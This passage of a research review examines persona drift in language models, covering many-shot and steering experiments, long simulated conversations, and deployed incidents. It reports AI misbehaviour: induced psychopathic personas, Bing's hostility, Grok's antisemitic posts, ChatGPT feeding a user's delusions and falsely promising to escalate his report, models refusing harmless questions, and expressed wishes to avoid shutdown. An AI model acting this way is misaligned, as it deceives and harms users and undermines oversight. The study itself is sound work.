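*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measured the curves in more detail and added steering to the same experiment. It tested chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with up to 128 examples. The main question sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Half the statements in each set called for a yes and half for a no, so a model couldn't match the persona by agreeing with everything.

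The probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve. It changed slowly at first, then rose quickly through 50% and levelled off near 100%. Bigelow and colleagues describe it with

log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds of the persona's answer before any examples, and m is the strength of steering. They fit b, γ, α and a to each model and question set.

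The formula differs from Arora and colleagues' law mainly in its exponent. When α is above zero, each example adds less evidence than the one before. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for instance, the first example adds 1 nat and the hundredth adds about 0.05. The total still has no upper limit, so enough examples would always outweigh the prior if the formula continued to hold.

With steering off, the odds are even when

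N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This makes a sharp prior harder to overcome than it is when every example counts equally. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.999, so that b is −6.9. With the same illustrative values of γ and α, the switch comes after about 48 examples. Raising the starting probability to 0.999999 doubles b to −13.8 and delays the switch to about 190 examples. In the simpler model, where every turn carried 0.5 nats, the same change only doubled the number of turns.

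The steering vectors were differences between average activations, like persona vectors. Steering towards the persona moved the whole curve left, so fewer examples were enough, and steering away moved it right. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior, because steering adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples are in the context.

The formula was fitted at some steering strengths and then used to predict the results at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the switching points. The switching points are the harder test, because much of each probability curve is flat and close to 100%, and even a crude formula could get those parts right.

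The formula puts steering and examples on the same scale, so a given amount of steering has the same effect as a certain number of examples. The Assistant Axis lacks such a scale. If the same relationship held there, adding a fixed push towards the assistant would delay a change of persona but not prevent it. Activation capping might do better, since it adds as large a push as necessary. However, when Bigelow and colleagues steered very strongly in either direction, the models' answers fell back towards chance, even with many examples in the context.

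Bigelow and colleagues also tested one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more. The larger model may have had a weaker prior towards the assistant, learned more from each example, or both. In any case, its size didn't stop it from adopting the personas. The comparison covers only one family of models, though, and they leave tests on more capable models to future work.

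Each point on their curves is an average of the model's probabilities over 100 randomly chosen sequences, and they note that the formula fits these averages better than it fits the individual results. A model that jumped from 5% to 95% in every sequence, but after different numbers of examples, would also produce a smooth average. So an S-shaped curve doesn't show that a persona takes hold gradually within a single conversation.

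### A new persona or a new task

After eighty answers in a psychopath's voice, the language model answers the eighty-first question as a psychopath would. According to the persona selection model, the eighty answers are evidence that this particular assistant is a psychopath. But the language model might instead have inferred that the user wants the pattern continued, since the chat looks like a questionnaire and a helpful assistant would follow its pattern. In that case, the assistant persona is intact and is doing what it understands its task to be.

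The shape of the curve can't settle the question, because tasks that don't involve a persona produce the same shape. Bigelow and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, after swapping the meanings of the three labels in the examples. Their formula predicted how the model learned the new labels with a correlation of 0.96, almost as well as it predicted the persona answers.

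Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found similar behaviour when they showed language models the results of biased coin flips. The models often started with a biased prior, then broadly followed Bayes' rule as results accumulated. The examples also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. If this carries over to personas, a system prompt that describes the assistant may offer limited protection once the context contains many answers that contradict that description.

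The model needed substantially more examples to learn the swapped labels in the labelling experiment than to answer as a psychopath, which slightly favours the persona explanation. Pre-training data contain many ruthless or vain characters but very few writers who call good news negative, so a model selecting from personas it already knew should find the psychopath more easily. However, the labelling task also had three possible answers instead of two, and its rule may have been harder to learn.

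A better test would use a task the examples don't cover. For instance, the model could answer eighty questions as a psychopath and then help a user write an apology to a friend. It should write a normal apology if it had only learned how to fill in the questionnaire, but might write a cold or manipulative one if it had taken on the character. Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues test for this, since their test questions come from the same sets as their examples.

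Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it became hostile in unrelated conversations. An equivalent test without training would put narrow examples of bad behavior in the context and then change the subject. If the model misbehaved on the new subject, it might have inferred that the assistant is malicious, or only that its task was to give bad answers to everything. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by adding a harmless reason for the examples, such as a note that they come from a quiz about fictional villains. The note should weaken the inference that the assistant is malicious, but it should make little difference if the model is just continuing a pattern.

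Another weakness of the persona questions is that they rely on the model's description of itself, so a "yes" to a psychopathic statement is only modest evidence of psychopathic values. HarmBench is closer to a test of what the model would do, but the law fits its results worst.

### Artificial contexts

The probability of the persona's answer rose to nearly 100%, so post-training had not made these chat models ignore strong evidence in the assistant's own turns.

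An ordinary conversation rarely contains evidence like this. The contexts in these experiments are long runs of near-identical questions whose answers all point the same way, and the model wrote none of those answers. The man who calls his assistant Dana writes only his own messages, so any replies in Dana's voice have to come from the model, which must start writing them while the assistant is still a much more probable speaker than Dana.

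His messages also vary much more than the questions do. He might spend three turns on the lake house, then go back to the cover letter, which is a typical request to an assistant. So the number of examples can't be converted into a number of turns. A model that switches after 24 planted answers might take hundreds of turns of real conversation to switch, or might never switch.

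## Experiments with long simulated conversations

When a model assigned a character writes its own side of a long conversation, the character tends to fade and the model's answers become more like the default assistant's. This is some of the best evidence for a strong pull towards the assistant persona. But when two models talk only to each other, they can end up far from ordinary assistance, often by exaggerating traits the assistant already has.

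### Drift within eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled test in which two copies of the same chat model talked for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a short program to score the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

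Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. Only one of the five categories of instruction concerned a character. The others covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember, so the experiment mostly measures how long the model keeps following instructions.

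Li and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the system prompt's share of this weight stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the weight were spread evenly, the share would also fall during each reply, so the conversation partner's messages seem to contribute more to the drop than length alone. The published example comes from one attention head and 12 conversations.

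Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by increasing the system prompt's share of attention, π. Their method replaces π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. This reduced drift but also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and did so more in the later rounds. Either remedy could work even if fading attention did not cause the drift, and Li and colleagues present that explanation as a hypothesis.

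### Returning to the default assistant

An instruction can stop working without the model returning to its usual character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested what replaces the instructed behavior by comparing seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families with and without an assigned persona. Each model played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, under a system prompt instructing it never to reveal that it was an AI.

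Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its childhood, fears and favourite books, or sent requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added test questions there, so they could measure personality, skills and refusals at different lengths without generating thousands of long conversations.

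The models' replies became less faithful to their characters in both settings. With ordinary requests, the decline was significant by round 7, and the replies never recovered. In the interviews, it became significant only in the final rounds. The models' measured personality traits also moved away from the characters' traits and towards those the same models showed with no persona.

Across the models, refusals of harmful requests also rose over the conversation, towards the rate without a persona. Gemma 3 27B at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully by describing pressure points in Lestat's voice, but it refused after 102 interview questions.

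The characters only partly reverted to the default assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for sets of words that distinguished the character's answers from the default ones, such as "Gaston" and "fights" in the character's answers and "As", "an" and "AI" in the default ones. They found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full conversation than at the start, so the characters were much harder to tell apart from the default assistant, but still distinguishable. Larger models kept their characters somewhat better.

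A model can recover its identity as an AI and still be more cautious than its default. After the interviews, models refused more harmless questions than they had at the start, and more than they did without a persona. After 102 interview rounds as Lestat, Gemma 3 27B called itself a safe and helpful AI assistant and refused to explain what kind of drug crack is. It did explain after 102 ordinary requests with the same Lestat prompt.

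### How strong the pull is

Exact Bayesian updating doesn't obviously predict this fading. Every reply in Lestat's voice is further evidence for Lestat, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so a character that was most probable at the start should have stayed that way. Ordinary requests may have shifted the probability toward the assistant, because people usually send them to assistants, but the characters also faded in interviews about childhood, where the questions suit a person better than a chatbot. The system prompt probably loses influence as the conversation gets longer.

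We can include this in the log-odds formula. Suppose the system prompt supplies s nats of evidence for the character, and the model gives that evidence a weight w, which starts at 1 and falls. Ignoring the other messages, the log-odds of the assistant are

L = L₀ − w · s

If L₀ is 6.9 and s is 9, the character starts ahead by about 8 to 1. Once w has fallen to 0.6, the assistant leads by more than 4 to 1. If L₀ were zero, the character would still be far ahead even with w at 0.6. The return to the assistant suggests a concentrated prior, but we can't tell how concentrated, because a weaker prior with faster forgetting would produce the same curve.

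A base model would be a useful comparison. If it stopped playing Lestat just as quickly but didn't settle into any particular persona afterward, losing the character would be a general problem with long contexts, and post-training would determine only which persona replaces it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Luz de Araujo and colleagues report such a test.

Returning to the assistant persona also differs from staying in it under pressure. A model told to play Lestat may still be an assistant giving a performance, as Danilov and colleagues' results suggest. If so, it returns to the assistant persona simply by no longer acting. The man who wants to talk to Dana has to displace an assistant that isn't acting, and he has no system prompt to help him.

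The models that were assigned no persona answered the same interviews, including questions about where they grew up and their happiest memories. They scored poorly throughout on a measure that drops when a model refers to itself as a language model, so they apparently kept describing themselves as AIs for 100 rounds. This is weak evidence that the assistant persona lasts through long conversations, because the judge was comparing the models with characters they hadn't been asked to play, and a fixed list of questions puts less pressure on a model than a user who responds to each answer.

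### Reminders and what they correct

Newer models also lose their assigned characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play students with moderate or severe ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms.

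Compared with no intervention, all the reminders reduced the rate of drift:

| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona description again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

Repeating the full description worked less well than we might expect if fading attention were the only cause. But each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, so the model wrote most replies without it. The scoring also favored the most successful method, because another model wrote the instructions for that method after seeing how far each of the 18 symptoms had moved, and the judges then rated those same symptoms.

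Leins and colleagues left out the default persona and students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. We'd expect so little drift if models drift towards the default, since a character that starts close to it can't get much closer. But the rating scale could also explain the result. A student who shows almost no ADHD symptoms can't show many fewer, so the rating would stay flat even if other parts of the character changed.

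### When models talk to each other

In the experiments above, the model ended up as the default assistant after losing another character. Conversations between two copies of a model show what can happen to the default assistant itself when neither copy has a task.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of conversations between Claude instances began with philosophy, moved on to mutual gratitude, and ended in symbols with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

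Ko and Geiping cite an explanation by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If every message made a trait 10% stronger, it would be almost seven times as strong after 20 messages. A small bias in the default assistant would therefore be enough to produce a strong tendency, without a new character entering the conversation.

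To look for attractors more widely, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms, with one participant supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Their main comparisons covered seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. They converted each message into an embedding, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the conversations ended.

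They report that each model's conversations with itself settled in a region of its own. Their main score for this divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, W(A). All the scores were above 1, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08, and they take this as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points always equals

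W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where μ_A and μ_B are the centres of the two sets. Dividing by W(A) can never give less than 1, and two identical sets would score 2. So the threshold of 1 tells us nothing about separation.

Other results support a weaker version of the claim. Conversation endpoints grouped by model slightly better than chance and didn't group by topic. Repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places, and the pattern remained when the participants had no side to defend. Each model therefore probably has a recognisable way of ending a conversation, but each model's range of endings is broad and overlaps with those of other models.

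### Other personas or exaggerated assistants

The models' text is more informative than its embeddings. A judge model scored agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average score rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. Positive sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.48, while rebuttals became less common. The participants had instructions to disagree, so this looks like another assigned role giving way to an assistant's tendency to be agreeable.

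Claude Haiku often stopped debating to comment on the conversation itself, and such comments made up about a third of its argumentative moves, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. Grok remained the most combative model, with an average agreement of 0.12. These behaviors could all come from different versions of an assistant, since developers give their models different manners.

The late conversations exaggerated some of the assistant's traits but lost others. An assistant usually qualifies its claims, but hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10, and the models relied much less on logic and evidence. The end of the Claude Opus 4 conversations is harder to classify. The gratitude resembles an assistant's politeness taken to an extreme, but a few repeated symbols hardly express a character. The symbols may be closer to the breakdown Marks and colleagues describe, which occurs when a model repeats one word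 for too long.

The models' stated views also changed. After each turn, Ko and Geiping gave the participants a questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers whichever side they had started on, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok kept a strongly supportive position. We'd expect answers to become more neutral if the assistant persona was returning, because many developers train their assistants to be even-handed. But the fact that some models changed sides suggests that their partner's arguments mattered too.

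The partner also affected each model's manner. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, although GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. Some positive movement would appear even if partners had no influence, because chance variation in a model's usual endpoint affects both the starting point and the direction of measurement. The judge's scores are better evidence of influence. They show that models commented on the conversation more often when talking to Claude Haiku than to themselves.

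Some mirroring may come from how software presents the conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied conversations between simulated clients and advisers, in which one model can start to copy the other, which they call echoing. They stored each message with its true speaker, then relabelled the history for each model so that its own messages were marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. Human raters found no echoing after this change. The client's persona also drifted less, although the weights and the words of the history were the same. Some apparent persona drift is therefore confusion about who wrote what. This confusion may not explain Li and colleagues' result, since they already placed the partner's messages in the user's turns.

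### Different meanings of drift

These studies use the same word for quite different measurements:

| Study | What counts as drift | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Following an instruction less well | Short programs |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Moving away from an assigned character's knowledge, style and traits | A judge model |
| Leins and colleagues | A change in ADHD symptoms during the conversation | Four judge models |
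| Luo and Laban | Answering the same questions about oneself differently from before | Distance between embeddings |

A distance between embeddings has no direction, so it can't distinguish a return to the assistant from a move to a third character. Asking a model about its persona can also fail to reveal drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models still described their assigned character correctly when asked, but showed less and less of it in conversation.

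Model judges can also introduce errors. *Persistent Personas?* compared 250 of its judge's ratings with those of one of its researchers. Agreement was almost perfect on refusals (a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but barely better than chance when comparing the quality of general answers (0.12), partly because both answers were often equally good. The evidence that refusals returned is therefore more reliable than the evidence about how well the models followed general instructions. In the ADHD study, the same four models played the students and judged them, so they could share a mistaken idea of what the symptoms look like.

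The simulated users may matter most. The interviewer who questioned Lestat read from a list, so the questions didn't depend on his answers. Two models in conversation do respond to each other, but both have an assistant's habits and neither has a task beyond the conversation. Lu and colleagues' simulated users had a goal, but it was to evoke interesting behaviour. A real user might tire of the conversation, object to a strange reply, or go back to asking about a cover letter, and any of these could change where the conversation ends up.

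## Reports from deployed assistants

Deployed assistants talk with real users, unlike assistants tested in simulated conversations. News reports of an assistant behaving badly show that it can depart from its persona, but not how often it does, because people rarely report normal conversations. The explanation usually comes from the company that runs the assistant, which has more data than anyone else but also a reputation to protect.

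### Bing and the limit on turns

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine Bing, using OpenAI's GPT-4. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that his spouse didn't love him (Fortune, 2023). It sometimes called itself Sydney, but that was the developers' code name for the project, so the name alone is weak evidence of a new character.

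About a week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first days of testing, that Bing could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two likely causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The first cause is a failure to follow the conversation and needn't involve another character. The second is close to the sharpened-prior view, since the user's manner changes how the assistant is likely to write.

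In *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (The Irish Times, 2023), Roose reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, didn't know why Bing had confessed its love, though he thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

Microsoft soon limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reports that the limits had risen to 30 and 300 by June. In an April document, *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft called the problem "conversational drift". The term covered repetitive or unhelpful replies as well as replies in the wrong tone, so it is broader than persona drift.

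A turn limit makes sense if evidence against the assistant persona accumulates. With the earlier illustrative prior of 0.999 and 0.5 nats of evidence per turn, another persona would still be very unlikely after five turns but almost certain after thirty. But a short session would also help if the model just loses track of the questions, so we can't infer the cause from the remedy. We also can't conclude much from the later increase to 30 turns, because Microsoft was changing the product daily.

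In a follow-up post, Microsoft attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" of a kind that its internal testing wouldn't typically find. It had also said that about 1% of chats contained 50 or more messages. If that figure counts both sides, those chats had at least 25 turns, well past the point where Microsoft had noticed trouble. Most long chats may therefore have gone normally, although many users may not have reported problems.

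Conversation length probably wasn't the only problem. Bing also insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it, an exchange that could happen within a few messages. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had told a user in India, months before Roose's conversation, "You are alone and powerless." Some of this hostility may have been part of the model's default character. These replies clearly show that Bing departed from the character Microsoft intended, but they are weaker evidence that a firmly trained assistant persona gave way.

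### Grok and a change of instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its Nazi references were unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored outdated instructions, which remained active for 16 hours until xAI disabled the chatbot.

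To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and observed how Grok's behaviour changed. It blamed three lines: a statement that Grok wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging, and an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

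Removing lines and retesting gives better evidence about a cause than reviewing a few bad conversations. However, the quoted statement doesn't say how often Grok gave bad replies with and without each line. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new version told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line isn't among the three xAI blamed, though both changes could have contributed. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably did too.

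Grok's persona changed mainly because its instructions did. The instruction to reflect a post's tone also increased the context's influence on its replies. An extremist message is usually only weak evidence about how an assistant will reply, since assistants can disagree with their users. But when a model is instructed to match the message, a single post could have an effect that might otherwise take dozens of turns or never happen.

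Instructions caused the change, so it wasn't drift. It also went beyond ordinary role-play, because the instructions asked for a manner of speaking and Grok's values changed as well. The case shows that a few lines of instructions can override a deployed assistant's values within hours, but not whether Grok would have kept its original values through a long conversation under its usual instructions.

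### ChatGPT in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) reports a claim from a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with the teenager, six times as often as he did. The count alone doesn't show what ChatGPT advised, because a reply urging someone to get help may also mention suicide.

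OpenAI's explanation was that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The weights don't change during the conversation, so the training must be losing some of its influence on the answers. The context may have made a more compliant version of the assistant likely, or the model may have stopped using earlier messages properly. In OpenAI's example, the assistant changes what it will do but shows no sign of taking on another identity.

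The difference between identity and judgement is clearer in another case. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had found critical internet vulnerabilities and that the world's fate was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of the exchange in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation for review at OpenAI and said that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler describes these as false promises.

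After nearly a month of conversation with Brooks, ChatGPT still presented itself as OpenAI's assistant, but its judgement and honesty had failed badly. Asking it only what it was might therefore have revealed no problem. The default assistant may have been overly agreeable from the start, or a more extreme version may have emerged during the conversation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could present Brooks's later claims to the same model in a new chat and see whether it endorsed them as readily.

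### OpenAI's tests and what they measure

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 after working with more than 170 clinicians. The company's report on the update, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives automatically scored results from three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. Clinicians separately compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o.

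| Topic | Desired behaviour, earlier GPT-5 | Desired behaviour, October GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automatic scores may make the improvement look too large. In the first row, the failure rate fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. We'd expect the clinicians' figure to be larger, since OpenAI had already reported that the original GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. The two evaluations may have used different conversations or standards. OpenAI also used the same written descriptions of good behaviour to train the model and to score it, which could inflate the automatic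 scores. The clinicians' ratings were imperfect too, since they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations, using real-world scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable, but doesn't say whether this refers to individual replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, only about 13% of conversations with 40 replies would contain no failure. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use.

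The emotional reliance test is the closest to the example of the man who calls his assistant Dana. OpenAI wants the model to respond warmly to users who prefer it to people, while encouraging their other relationships. The rise from 50% to 97% after one update suggests developers can change this behavior quickly.

*ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a watchdog's finding that the teen version encourages children to keep chatting and acts like an always-available friend. The teen version is a different product with its own safeguards, so the finding doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's score. If the model is this friendly from the first message, the behaviour is part of its default persona rather than a result of drift.

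In May 2026, OpenAI further reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

These tests measure whether the model takes into account how earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. This requires giving the context more weight, whereas resisting persona drift may require giving some of it less. A model that protected its persona by ignoring what users had said would do badly. The ideal assistant would keep updating its beliefs about the user without changing its own values.

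Since the May update, ChatGPT can also use short factual notes about earlier conversations in a new chat when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI designed these notes for rare, high-risk cases and keeps them for a limited time, so they shouldn't carry a character like Dana from one chat to the next. But starting a new chat no longer guarantees that earlier ones won't affect the answer.

### System cards in 2026

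A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent cards cover behaviour over several turns, though mostly in conversations where someone might be seeking help with something harmful.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 but finds that it raises concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. The July card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's behaviour over several turns as similar to Opus 4.8's. On a new set of conversations about election integrity, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In other areas, when Opus 5 was trying to reduce the harm from a risky activity, it sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than Anthropic wanted.

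Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its website's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better, in short and longer conversations. With Grok, instructions had weakened the assistant's values. A deployed assistant's behaviour therefore depends partly on text the company places in the context, so we can't attribute all of its stability to post-training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes multi-turn jailbreak tests and mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, lists the same two kinds of test. Because the simulated users are adversarial, a failure rate from these tests wouldn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

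A model's character can also change without affecting its safety scores. Anthropic includes character traits in an automated audit of a model's behaviour, which could help detect a change that doesn't affect its refusals.

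## Comparisons across RLHF training steps and model sizes

Companies often change a deployed assistant's weights, instructions and safeguards together, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what more training alone would do. Researchers get better evidence by comparing models that differ mainly in size or amount of post-training. Size and post-training both clearly affect the traits a model expresses. There is much less evidence on whether they make the assistant persona harder to shift, because most of these studies measure how often a trait appears, not how much context it takes to remove it.

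### Questions written by a model

Perez and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their simplest method, they had a language model write statements that someone with a given trait would agree or disagree with, then used a model to filter out the poor ones. They produced 154 datasets, and human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. They tested models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,000 RLHF steps.

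With more RLHF, the models' answers expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. In their answers, larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. Larger models also repeated users' opinions back to them more often, but the number of RLHF steps had little effect on this. Post-training makes some other kinds of answers rarer, including the psychopathic ones that Arora and colleagues tested for.

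A higher rate of a trait doesn't show that the prior over personas is more concentrated. If persona k has weight w_k and says yes to a question with probability y_k, the model says yes at a rate of

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_K y_K

A 90% rate of yes answers could come from one persona that says yes 90% of the time, or from a mixture with 90% of its weight on personas that always say yes and 10% on personas that always say no. More RLHF could therefore raise the rate by changing the assistant's opinion, making other personas rarer, or both.

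Agreement with the user is a partial exception, because it measures how much the context affects the answer. A model that gives liberals and conservatives different answers about immigration doesn't have firm views on it. But the model may still have a very firm character as an assistant who agrees with everyone.

### Reliable test scores from changeable models

Personality tests can show whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two standard tests of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each model answered under 1,250 combinations of wording and short biographies (one described a person who likes to remodel homes), with an instruction to match the biography.

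One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of n questions, it is

α = [n / (n − 1)] · [1 − (s₁² + … + s_n²) / s_T²]

where s_i² is the variance of the answers to question i and s_T² is the variance of the total score. If a talkative character also enjoys parties and makes friends easily, the answers rise and fall together, the total varies a lot, and α is close to 1. If the answers are unrelated, α is close to 0.

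For the base model PaLM 62B, α ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, depending on the trait. The instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The two tests also agreed with each other only after instruction tuning, as their average correlations show:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
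| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Reliability generally improved with size among the instruction-tuned models but not among the base models.

This is, if anything, evidence against the idea that training fixes a personality. A model with a completely fixed persona would give the same scores for every biography, leaving no variance from which to calculate α. The reliable models changed their answers coherently from one biography to the next. Each question was in a separate prompt, so the models couldn't have achieved this coherence by copying their earlier answers.

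Prompts easily changed the traits that the same models displayed. When Serapio-García and colleagues asked for a trait at one of nine levels, the requested and measured levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 in eleven of the twelve models they tested. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make a model better at maintaining whatever character the prompt describes. Base models may also score badly partly because they are bad at filling in questionnaires.

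### Instability at every size

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's answers vary when it has no biography to follow. They gave 71 questions from two personality tests, in 250 different orders, to models with from 1 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. They kept earlier answers in the context and always took the most probable next token, so any variation came from the order of the questions.

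Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. However, a model that answers 4 in nine of ten orderings and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. They also warn about rare answers two or three standard deviations from the average, but at 0.3, three standard deviations is less than one point. Averaging across questions could still obscure a few on which the answers vary widely.

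Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement with size may partly be a ceiling effect. Larger models gave more extreme scores, such as very high agreeableness, and extreme scores have less room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that average m can't have a standard deviation above √((m − 1)(5 − m)). That limit is 2 when the average is 3 and about 0.6 when it is 4.9.

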